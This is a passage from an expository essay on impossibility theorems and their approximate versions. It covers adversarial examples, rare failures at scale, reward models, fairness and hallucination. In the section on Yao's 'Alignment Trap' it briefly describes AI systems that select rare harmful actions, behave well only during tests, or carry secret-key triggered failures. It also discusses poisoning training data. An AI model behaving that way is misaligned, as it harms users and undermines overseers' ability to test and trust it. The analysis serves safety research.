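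*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion for "optimal" programming languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. Every algorithm for the halting problem in such a language, even one allowed to give wrong answers, fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive constant as programs get longer.

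The proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew this number could run all the programs until that many had halted, and would then know that the rest never will. The number therefore has no description much shorter than n bits. An algorithm that failed on very few programs would estimate the number closely enough to give a shorter description than is possible.

### How close a rare failure is

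Suppose an attacker can alter an input made up of 10,000 binary coordinates, each drawn independently at random. A method fails on a set S of inputs with total probability 0.001. How many coordinates must the attacker change to turn a given input into a failure?

Let f(x) be the smallest number of changes that takes the input x into S. Changing one coordinate changes f by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any such function of n independent coordinates. If the average of f is a, then

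P(f ≤ a − b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n),

and the same bound holds for P(f ≥ a + b).

Inputs in S have f = 0, so setting b = a in the inequality gives 0.001 ≤ exp(−2a²/n). The average distance a is therefore at most √(n · ln(1000)/2), or about 186. The same calculation for values above the average shows that f exceeds its average by 186 or more with probability at most 0.001. At least 99.9% of inputs are therefore within about 372 changes of a failure, or 3.7% of the coordinates.

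Making failures much rarer helps little. If S has probability 10^(−12) instead of 0.001, the distance rises only from 372 to about 558. The distance grows like √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the input as the number of coordinates n rises. With a million coordinates and a failure probability of 0.001, changing about 0.37% of the coordinates is enough. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it also explains why coalitions of a few multiples of √n voters can be so powerful.

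An attacker may know that a failure is nearby without knowing how to reach it. Suppose the method fails on the roughly 0.1% of inputs that have at least 5,155 ones. A typical input has 5,000 ones and needs 155 more. Flipping 372 coordinates at random adds that many with probability below one in a trillion, so blind search is hopeless here, unlike the random search for manipulations described earlier. An attacker who can tell which changes bring a failure closer can reach one by flipping 155 zeros to ones.

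Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, give an algorithm that finds a nearby failure in polynomial time whenever the failure set S has non-negligible probability. It goes through the coordinates one at a time, estimates how each value affects the chance of landing in S, and makes the changes that raise this chance enough. It must be able to sample new inputs and test whether an input is in S. The same paper includes a proof that any method whose tests don't depend on earlier results can need exponentially many tests.

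### Images and adversarial examples

In 2018 and 2019, several researchers used concentration of measure to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Typically, an attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved that such examples are unavoidable for data spread over high-dimensional spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended this to every concentrated space. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong in such a space, nearly every input is close to one of its errors.

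The same argument applies to training data. If a training set has 10,000 independent examples and a deterministic learning procedure gives a bad result for 0.1% of such sets, then replacing about 372 examples is enough to make it give a bad result for almost any such set, even if every replacement is correctly labeled.

But the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the concentration explanation on standard image collections by looking for possible error regions with few other images nearby. A classifier that made errors only in the regions they found would be much less vulnerable than the best classifiers at the time. Concentration therefore could not be the only cause of the vulnerability, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) recounts the conclusion that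 it explains only a small part.

People recognise slightly altered images without trouble, so robust classification must be possible for natural images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the data in at least one class occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. The earlier impossibility theorems need not apply to such data. The paper also gives an example of a degenerate rule, a classifier that always answers "dog", which is very robust if 95% of the images show dogs and 5% show cats.

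More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared versions of the same images at different resolutions. At higher resolutions, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space. This violates the assumptions of the concentration theorems. One such theorem, for instance, bounds the share of a class that is safe from alterations of size r by

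U · exp(−πr²)/(2πr),

where U is the highest density of the class. If U grows exponentially with the number of pixels, the bound can become useless.

Even so, adversarial examples became easier to construct as the resolution rose. Forcing one particular wrong answer required only slightly larger alterations than causing any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies mainly in the geometry of the data or in the design of neural networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise concludes that concentration probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The calculation with 10,000 independent coordinates doesn't predict how large an alteration these attacks require.

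### Coin flips that an adversary cannot foresee

Randomness can also defeat an adversary, as in the consensus problem in distributed computing. Several computers each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same bit by exchanging messages. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. The others can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one, and an adversary who controls the delays can keep the group undecided forever.

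Michael Ben-Or published a randomised protocol in 1983 that gets around this theorem when fewer than half the computers can crash. In each round, the computers report their current bits, and any computer that sees the same bit from more than half the group proposes that bit. The computers then exchange proposals. A computer that sees at least one proposal adopts the proposed bit, and it decides on that bit if it sees more proposals than the permitted number of crashes. A computer that sees no proposal flips a coin to choose its next bit.

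No round can contain proposals for both bits, because any two majorities share a computer, so the computers never decide on different bits, whatever the adversary does. The protocol relaxes only the requirement to finish, from certainty to probability 1. The adversary can delay messages after seeing the coin flips but can't choose how the coins land. For a given number of computers, there is always some minimum chance that enough coins land the same way and the group soon decides. If each stretch of rounds produces a decision with probability at least p, the chance of still being undecided after k stretches is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

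Runs that never end still exist, but they have probability zero, and the adversary can't force the computers into one because, as in smoothed analysis, randomness enters after the adversary's choices. The protocol may take very long in a large group, but an undecided round only causes delay.

This protection disappears if an attacker can overwrite the coin flips. Etesami and colleagues study protocols in which n participants each send one message and the messages together determine a bit. Suppose the bit is normally 1 with probability 1/n. An attacker who can replace √n of the messages, up to logarithmic factors, can make it 1 almost every time.

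### A million tries

Repetition makes rare failures likely even when nobody is looking for them. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million tries and 95% over three million.

| Failure rate per try | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries | 1 billion tries |
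|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies this arithmetic to an AI system that makes 1,000 decisions a second. With a failure rate of one in a billion, the system would fail every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 times a year.

The table assumes independent tries. If a million copies of a system each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but all succeed or fail together, the chance of any failure is one in a million, and if one fails, they all do. The average number of failures is one with or without independence. Independence makes at least one failure more likely but a mass failure much less likely.

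### Does a capable system turn rare failures into certain ones?

*The Alignment Trap* argues that machine learning can't make a highly capable AI system safe. Yao counts a system as safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophic harm. One objection is that many algorithms with bad worst cases work well in practice. Yao replies that advanced AI is different, for three reasons:

1. A capable system whose goals conflict with human values will look for unusual cases that it can exploit, so the situations it brings about are not random.
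2. A more capable system is better at finding such cases.
3. A single failure could be catastrophic or existential, so the system has to be safe on the first attempt.

If all of this is true, a low average failure rate offers little protection. But each premise can fail separately.

A system that plans its own actions can select rare harmful ones, whereas a program that classifies X-rays doesn't choose which patients come in, although an outside attacker might alter the images. Suppose the planning system independently generates N candidate actions, each harmful with probability δ, and takes the one with the highest score. If the score is unrelated to harm, the chosen action is harmful with probability δ, however large N is. If harmful actions always score highest, the probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, the same formula as for repeated tries. With a million candidates and δ at one in a million,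 this is 63%.

The probability can't exceed Nδ, so with the same δ, choosing among 1,000 candidates raises it to at most 0.1%. A guarantee about random actions can therefore hold under limited optimisation, but it fails under heavy optimisation if the system's score favours harmful actions. This is why Yao assumes goals that conflict with human values. Yao also mentions systems that behave well only during tests. These undermine the guarantee even without a search, because the tests no longer measure how the system behaves outside them.

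To find rare failures, a search needs either some sign that it is getting closer or enough attempts to succeed by luck. The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues relies on independent coordinates and on a test that recognises failures. A system has no such test if it can discover whether an action is disastrous only by taking it.

Yao's example of a hidden failure is a system that behaves catastrophically only when its input matches a secret cryptographic key, so nobody can verify its safety without breaking the cryptography. Triggering the failure is just as hard for anyone who lacks the key, though this offers no protection against whoever planted it. Someone making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding a random 128-bit key.

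A low failure rate offers less protection when a single failure is irreversible. If a process has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each try and can't recover from a failure, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a million independent tries. If someone can repair each failure, the same million tries lead to one repair on average. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues for worst-case standards in alignment because some harms would be permanent, and because rare losses can outweigh everything else even when average performance is good.

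Yao and Navaie differ on what standard follows. Yao treats a failure rate of at most 10^(−9) as a requirement for high-impact systems. Navaie uses the same figure, which aviation regulators apply per flight-hour, only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the failure statistics and stable conditions that would make a numerical target meaningful. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and irreversible, so a system whose errors are minor needs much weaker evidence.

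Yao's theorem does not support the paper's further claim that verifying a tolerance as small as 10^(−9) is computationally intractable in any sufficiently complex system. The theorem applies only if the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero failure rate the system could have. With m-bit inputs that are all equally likely, this rate is 2^(−m), so the theorem does not cover a tolerance of 10^(−9) once inputs reach 30 bits. For such inputs, about three billion random tests without a failure would establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within that tolerance. Such testing takes substantial resources and requires a reliable way to recognise failures, and the result applies only to inputs like those tested.

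### Small errors that people can correct

For many tasks, the average is the right thing to measure. Suppose a system sorts a million customer requests a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of going to the wrong department, where somebody needs five minutes to redirect it. The company can expect about 1,000 errors a year, and in most years the number will be within about 60 of that. Redirecting 1,000 requests takes roughly 83 hours. A guarantee that no request is ever misdirected would save at most that much work, so it isn't worth much.

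Computer scientists accept this kind of trade-off in the sorting algorithm quicksort, which Yao cites as the standard example. Quicksort repeatedly picks one item and divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after. For a million items, this takes about 25 million comparisons on average but 500 billion in the worst case. If the program picks the dividing items at random, the average holds for every list, because nobody can prepare a bad list without knowing the random choices. An unlucky run is merely slow, and the user can stop it and start again.

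Requiring a guarantee for the worst case can also lead back to degenerate rules. A system that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, and the classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust, but neither is useful. If the possible errors are minor, a useful system with a known error rate is better.

This argument assumes that people notice and correct errors before they add up, and that the errors are reasonably independent. If a million copies of a model share a flaw, an unusual news event could trigger it in all of them on the same day, and a mistake that is harmless in one conversation could become a serious problem before anybody can fix it.

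## Impossibility results about AI systems and their approximate versions

Researchers have proved impossibility theorems about training AI systems on human preferences, reaching agreement with them, making their risk scores fair and keeping their answers true. The relaxed versions of these four results behave very differently from one another.

### Reward models and Condorcet cycles

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts these comparisons. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a random person prefers response y to response z with probability

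e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)),

where r is the score.

Scores put the responses in order, so they can't represent a majority that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that cycles are the only obstacle:

> Suppose no two responses are tied. A reward model can give the majority's choice in every pair the higher score if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

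The paper then analyzes how likely a cycle is, assuming that at least three labelers each rank all n responses independently and without ties. If every ranking is equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture, the chance of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially as n grows. This can be shown by dividing the responses into groups of three. A labeler's rankings within separate groups are independent, and three labelers produce a cycle within any one group with probability 1/18. The probability that three labelers produce no cycle is therefore at most (17/18)^(n/3), which is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300.

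Impartial culture treats all responses as equally good, so the paper extends the result to the Luce model. Each response has a weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, a cycle again becomes almost certain as n grows.

This extension reveals less about human preferences than it seems to, because the cycles come from polling only a few people. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers a response of weight v to one of weight w with probability v/(v + w). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model can fit the population's preferences perfectly. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three labelers produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, but 1,001 labelers almost never do. The theorem fixes the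 number of labelers while the number of responses grows, and its constants depend on the number of labelers.

Real populations need not follow the Luce model. If a third of people hold each of Condorcet's three rankings, adding labelers will not remove the cycle. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Finding a cycle requires several people to compare the same three responses, but preference datasets often consist of isolated pairs. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but its "voters" are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. It also counts a subject if any three of six metrics produce a cycle among any three models. With just ten models, each subject would have 2,400 chances to produce a cycle. In elections, where the voters are people, cycles at the top are rare, as the American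 ranked-choice data showed.

Counting a single cycle among hundreds of responses as failure is also a very strict test. A more useful measure is the share of pairs that the best reward model gets wrong. Every cyclic group of three contains at least one wrong pair, and with n responses each pair belongs to n − 2 groups of three. The share of wrong pairs is therefore at least a third of the share of groups that cycle. Under impartial culture, this lower bound is about 1.9% with three labelers and 2.9% with very many. The error therefore doesn't vanish, but with many labelers the wrong pairs are nearly tied.

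### Replacing the score with a lottery

The reward models in ordinary RLHF avoid cycles but violate IIA, which is a worse problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on a proof that reward models based on the Bradley–Terry formula order responses as the Borda count does. Suppose two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets seven points and blue six, so a fully optimised model answers "red", although a majority put blue first. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two.

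Google DeepMind researchers introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score. It then trains two language models against each other to produce the response that people prefer. At the equilibrium of this game, no other way of answering wins more than half the comparisons against either model.

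Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that such methods approximate a maximal lottery, an older voting rule that picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. If one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it. If three responses form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a. The margins are 20, 10 and 40 points, so the probabilities are 1/7 for a, 4/7 for b and 2/7 for c. Whichever response we compare it with, people prefer the lottery's choice half the time.

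This is a genuine escape from the representation problem, since the lottery exists for every pattern of preferences and is not a disguised dictatorship. It has three costs:

- The same question can get different answers on different occasions.
- The lottery protects minorities only when there is no overall winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, that response gets all the probability.
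- Labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences. The maximal lottery always picks a Condorcet winner, which no strategyproof lottery over three or more options can do, as Brandt and his co-authors showed.

The first drawback may arise often. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* shows that under the Luce model with three labelers, the chance that some response beats all others falls roughly as 1/√n. With a large odd number of labelers, the rate is close to 1/n. The paper counts this as a benefit because the equilibrium then mixes several responses, which preserves diverse opinions. But these results also assume a fixed number of labelers. A large population that follows the Luce model with distinct weights has an overall winner, and the lottery always picks it.

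Randomness doesn't remove every version of Arrow's theorem, either. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that use only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues, as preference training does. When issues have at least three possible outcomes and the rule may return any combination of rankings, no such rule satisfies all of the following: probabilistic versions of Pareto efficiency (a form of unanimity), IIA and a convergence condition. With two outcomes per issue, the impossibility no longer holds, and majority voting on a large enough sample comes close to the best achievable agreement with the population.

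### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much agents must communicate to become aligned. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has a set of possible states of the world and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They agree if, on every task, any two agents' expectations of the objective differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

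The relaxation is thus part of the definition, and exact agreement is the case ε = δ = 0. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, every protocol must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits.

The bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero, so allowing a small disagreement helps in principle, but loosening the tolerance further saves little. Going from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.1 divides the bound by three, whereas halving the number of agents divides it by four. Requiring every pair of agents to agree is also demanding, because the number of pairs grows like N². It would grow like N if the AI systems only had to agree with one person.

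Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this bound supports that only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, ignoring an unspecified constant.

A second bound is more worrying, because it contains the number of states D:

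M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits.

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. A world described by 300 yes-or-no features has about 10^90 states, and loosening the tolerance does not help with so many. But the bound applies only to protocols in which the agents first reconcile their beliefs by one particular method and each message shifts those beliefs by a limited amount. A protocol that exploits some structure in the task might avoid the bound.

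The results for agents with limited computing power look worse still. Nayebi calculates that two such agents with a common starting point, one task and very loose tolerances could need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. That figure is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that many steps. But a separate lower bound shows that agents who learn by sampling may need a number of samples exponential in D. This bound comes from an example in which two agents' beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), as they might over one extremely rare state.

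A difference that small can change the expected value of an objective that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most about e^(−D). Missing it matters only if the rare state deserves far more weight than it gets in the expected value. Because a rare state might be such a case, namely a catastrophe, Nayebi recommends that overseers concentrate on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly.

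Nayebi finds agreement feasible when the list of objectives is short and the state space is small or has structure that a protocol can use. For agents with unlimited computing power, an explicit protocol needs at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, even if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low". Nayebi proposes agreeing on a few objectives, such as an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Asking for fewer objectives saves much more than accepting a slightly larger ε.

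In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) define "probably approximately aligned" policies, which are nearly optimal for a society, and derive a condition under which such policies exist. Because this condition is hard to meet in practice, they settle for "safe" policies, which only have to avoid destructive actions, and propose a way to check every action of an agent whose workings are unknown.

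### Fair risk scores

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labeled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount this dispute and the theorem that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in response:

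Suppose a score is calibrated within each of two groups. If the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of people who don't, then either the groups reoffend at equal rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, known as its base rate. Let x₁ be the average score of those who reoffend and x₀ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to its base rate, so

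p = x₀ + p(x₁ − x₀).

If both groups have the same x₀ and x₁, subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that either the base rates are equal or x₁ − x₀ = 1. In the second case, everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

The approximate version takes one more step. Write r for x₁ − x₀ in the first group. For a calibrated score, r is also the share of the variation in outcomes that the score explains, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose each of the two averages may differ between the groups by at most γ. The second group's base rate is a weighted average of its own x₁ and x₀, so replacing these with the first group's values changes the result by at most γ. Subtracting as before gives

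γ ≥ (1 − r) · |p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates.

Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and this inequality quantifies "nearly" in both cases. If the base rates differ by ten points and the score explains 20% of the variation, one of the averages must differ between the groups by at least eight points. A tolerance of one point requires a score that explains 90%. The bound is exact when the score explains the same share in both groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds the same pattern when calibration is also allowed to be slightly off, and describes the impossibility as one that "degrades smoothly".

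So the impossibility is robust for any fixed gap in base rates, and its constants are of ordinary size. But people may well accept a tolerance that the inequality allows. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that differences of 2%, 5% or even 10% are often satisfactory in practice. They study yes-or-no decisions, for which the usual requirements are equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision, the share of flagged people who turn out to be true positives. These quantities are linked by

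FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates and PPV is the precision.

When error rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio between groups. Suppose two groups have base rates of 40% and 30%, and a classifier misses 40% of actual positives in both. If its precision is 70% in the first group and 67% in the second, its false positive rates are 17.1% and 12.7%. All three measures are within five points across the groups, even though the classifier is far from perfect. But someone who should not be flagged is 35% more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

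Bell and colleagues varied the rates in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that pass. The number rises about 55-fold as the tolerance increases from zero to ten points. At a tolerance of five points, many combinations still pass when base rates differ by up to 20 points, and differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

They also give a formula for a version with accuracy in place of precision. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by g, the share of all pairs of error rates that pass is

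4γ/g − 4γ²/g².

For γ = 5 points and g = 20 points this is 75%. That figure doesn't show that relaxation helps, because this version was never impossible. A classifier that is wrong about 20% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups is 80% accurate in both, whatever their base rates. Half of the combinations that pass are also no better than random guessing. The results for precision are better evidence.

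For a test on real data, Bell and colleagues took five datasets and looked for lists of people to select, such as students to tutor, that met all three requirements with a precision of up to 70%. These are some of their results:

| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Women, men | 44%, 49% | All |
| Mathematics test, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 40%, 28% | 5–90% |
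| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women, men | 90%, 45% | 5–10% |
| German test, Ukraine | Rural, urban | 27%, 9% | None |
| Ukrainian test, Ukraine | Girls, boys | 4%, 11% | None |

The last row shows that a small gap does not guarantee success when the outcome is rare. The search also used the true outcomes to choose the lists. Bell and colleagues point out that for any list, some function selects it, because a function can look people up by their position in the dataset. A model that has to predict outcomes from people's characteristics may not find a successful list, so the search's successes show only that one exists.

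Approximately meeting three requirements does little to guarantee a fourth. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a classifier can pass a finite list of criteria and still fail another. Suppose the largest difference between the groups on any criterion is 0.2 on their scale, and the groups differ by at most 0.05 on each of three unrelated criteria. Then they differ by at least √(0.2² − 3 · 0.05²), or about 0.18, on some further criterion. However, the definition of a criterion is broad enough to include differences that few people would call unfair.

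For fair scores, the relaxation therefore helps whenever the people affected can accept a disparity of (1 − r) times the gap in base rates. Anyone can calculate this disparity before debating which definition of fairness to use.

### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli use computability theory to argue that no training method can prevent this. They represent the truth as a computable function that assigns one correct answer to every input, and count any other answer as a hallucination.

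The proof resembles Turing's for the halting problem. Take any family of models that a program can list as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and list all possible inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Now let the correct answer f(sᵢ) be one that none of the first i models gives to sᵢ. Model hₙ is then wrong on every input from sₙ onwards, so every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof constructs this f only to differ from the models' outputs and does not connect it to questions that people ask. Even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is f's output for that input. The theorem also gives no lower bound on how often a model hallucinates under a given distribution of inputs.

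Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as low as one likes, even though the model still fails on infinitely many inputs. Both can be true because any distribution over finite texts puts nearly all its probability on texts below some length. There are only finitely many of those, so a table of correct answers could cover them all, and the infinitely many errors would fall on longer texts that almost never occur.

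This decisively answers the computability argument, but it is weak reassurance about real models, because "enough" data may be far more than exists. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of 20 words. A practical model must generalise from a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and what matters is how often it then makes mistakes.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a lower bound on how often such models hallucinate about facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. A rule due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next fact will be new as the share of observations so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will be new.

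A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in such text, must therefore generate unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. Nothing in its training data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements are false. The hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus a correction for miscalibration and some small terms. A larger model or a better training algorithm doesn't help. More data helps only if it repeats those facts.

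*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, extends the argument to models that answer prompts and may decline to answer. It relates generating true statements to recognising them, which seems easier. Apart from correction terms, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or erroneous.

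These bounds apply to models that imitate their training data well. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is useless. A better design answers from a database of known facts and says "I don't know" otherwise. It is not calibrated in the sense of matching the training text, but it can still be useful if the database covers most of what people ask. Unlike the table of all short texts, such a system is easy to build for a narrow subject. For open-ended questions, the model has to estimate how reliable its answers are, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong.

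Kalai and co-authors argue that models still guess because evaluations reward it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always raises the expected score, even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. This penalty makes abstaining the better choice when the model doesn't know a fact, though it doesn't teach the model any new ones.

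### What separates the four results

| Problem | Relaxation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Misrepresent a few majority preferences | Depends on how often real preferences cycle |
| Reward models | Use a lottery instead of scores | Works, at the price of random answers and incentives to misreport |
| Agreement | Allow differences of ε, with failures at rate δ | Saves little; fewer objectives or states save much more |
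| Fair scores | Allow disparities of γ | Works if γ is at least (1 − r) times the gap in base rates |
| Hallucination | Allow rare errors | Works in principle; facts seen once keep the rate up for calibrated models |
| Hallucination | Allow "I don't know" | Works if the model can still answer most questions |

The theorems about cycles and computability show that at least one failure exists in a very large or infinite set. That is almost certain in a set so large, and the theorems don't establish what share of cases is affected. The results on risk scores and rarely mentioned facts are harder to dismiss because they give a minimum failure rate that depends on measurable quantities: the gap in base rates, the quality of the predictions, and the share of facts that appear once. Whether that minimum is acceptable depends on the use. A disparity of four points may be tolerable in choosing students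 to tutor but not in sentencing.

Nayebi's theorems set a minimum on the resources needed to succeed, not on the rate of failure, so a looser tolerance helps little. Whether that minimum is prohibitive depends mostly on how many objectives and states people insist on covering.

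## How to test whether a relaxation escapes an impossibility

A researcher who proposes a relaxation can examine it in seven steps. Some rest on theorems and others on judgement.

1. **List every rule that meets the original requirements exactly, including the degenerate ones.** This is a mathematical problem, and theorems often reduce it to a finite check.
2. **State the relaxed requirement and the distribution of inputs.** Both are judgements about what matters and what the rule will face.
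3. **Search small cases for rules that seldom fail and are far from everything on the list.** Finding one settles the matter for that size. Finding none doesn't rule one out at larger sizes, unless a theorem does.
4. **Track the violation rate as the problem grows.** Theorems give the limit for some rules. For the rest, the researcher has to extrapolate from simulations.
5. **Change failing inputs slightly.** Failures that fill a solid region survive independent noise, while those on a thin boundary fade. Whether real noise is independent is an empirical question.
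6. **Replace random inputs with a search for failures.** A failure is conclusive, but an unsuccessful search is only as convincing as the search was thorough.
7. **Weigh the violation rate by the cost of failures.** This is a judgement.

### A content policy and its exact solutions

Suppose a company wants a model to refuse a request exactly when the request is harmful and the user intends the harm. Annotators answer three questions about each request: whether it is harmful, whether the user intends the harm, and whether the model should refuse. Each annotator follows the policy, and the company records the majority's answer to each question.

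The recorded answers clash if one majority finds the request harmful and another finds the harm intended, but most annotators vote against refusing. If most vote to refuse, the answers can't clash, because everyone who votes to refuse also answers yes to the other two questions. The relaxed requirement might allow clashes on at most 1% of requests.

These questions have the form a, b, a-and-b, so the exact solutions are the oligarchies and the rules that always answer no to both "refuse?" and one of the other questions. The oligarchies include the one with no members, which always answers yes to every question.

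For other sets of questions, the researcher has to find the list. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, proved that the two-voter check described earlier works, and that an even smaller one often will. A rule for one voter can only keep, reverse or fix each answer, which gives 64 rules for three yes-or-no questions. If all the consistent ones are degenerate, an exception with more voters requires one of three things:

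- Changing some answer to a particular value never makes a consistent set of answers inconsistent.
- A consistent rule for two voters requires both to say yes on some questions and at least one to say yes on the others.
- A consistent rule for two voters uses the parity of their votes.

The content policy has an exception of the middle type, namely the oligarchy of two.

For constraints that depend only on the number of yes answers, Filmus also lists every voting rule whose results always satisfy the constraint. Suppose each annotator gives a request exactly one of three labels, and the company decides on each label by a separate vote. The only rules that always return exactly one label either copy one annotator or always return the same label.

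In the paper on sorting objects into categories, Filmus applies the same approach. Annotators might decide, for each pair of bug reports, whether the two are duplicates. The collective answers are inconsistent if A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C. If a rule for combining the annotators' answers seldom produces inconsistent results, and no pair is almost always judged different, then the rule is close to an oligarchy, which calls two reports duplicates only when every member of some fixed group does.

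A relaxation may also hold the collective answers to a weaker constraint than the annotators' own answers. *Triviality of promise polymorphisms* extends the two-voter check to this case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol proved the paper's main results and wrote them in the proof-checking language Lean, so AI can already do some of the mathematics in this step.

The company could, for instance, require only that every request the model refuses be harmful and intended. Majority voting always satisfies this, but so does a rule that never refuses anything. The researcher would then have to add a requirement that excludes rules this permissive.

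### Searching small cases

With three annotators, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to turn the votes on one question into a collective answer, so there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, rules for the three questions. A computer can calculate the exact violation rate of each. With four annotators there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ rules, so the researcher has to sample them or use an optimiser.

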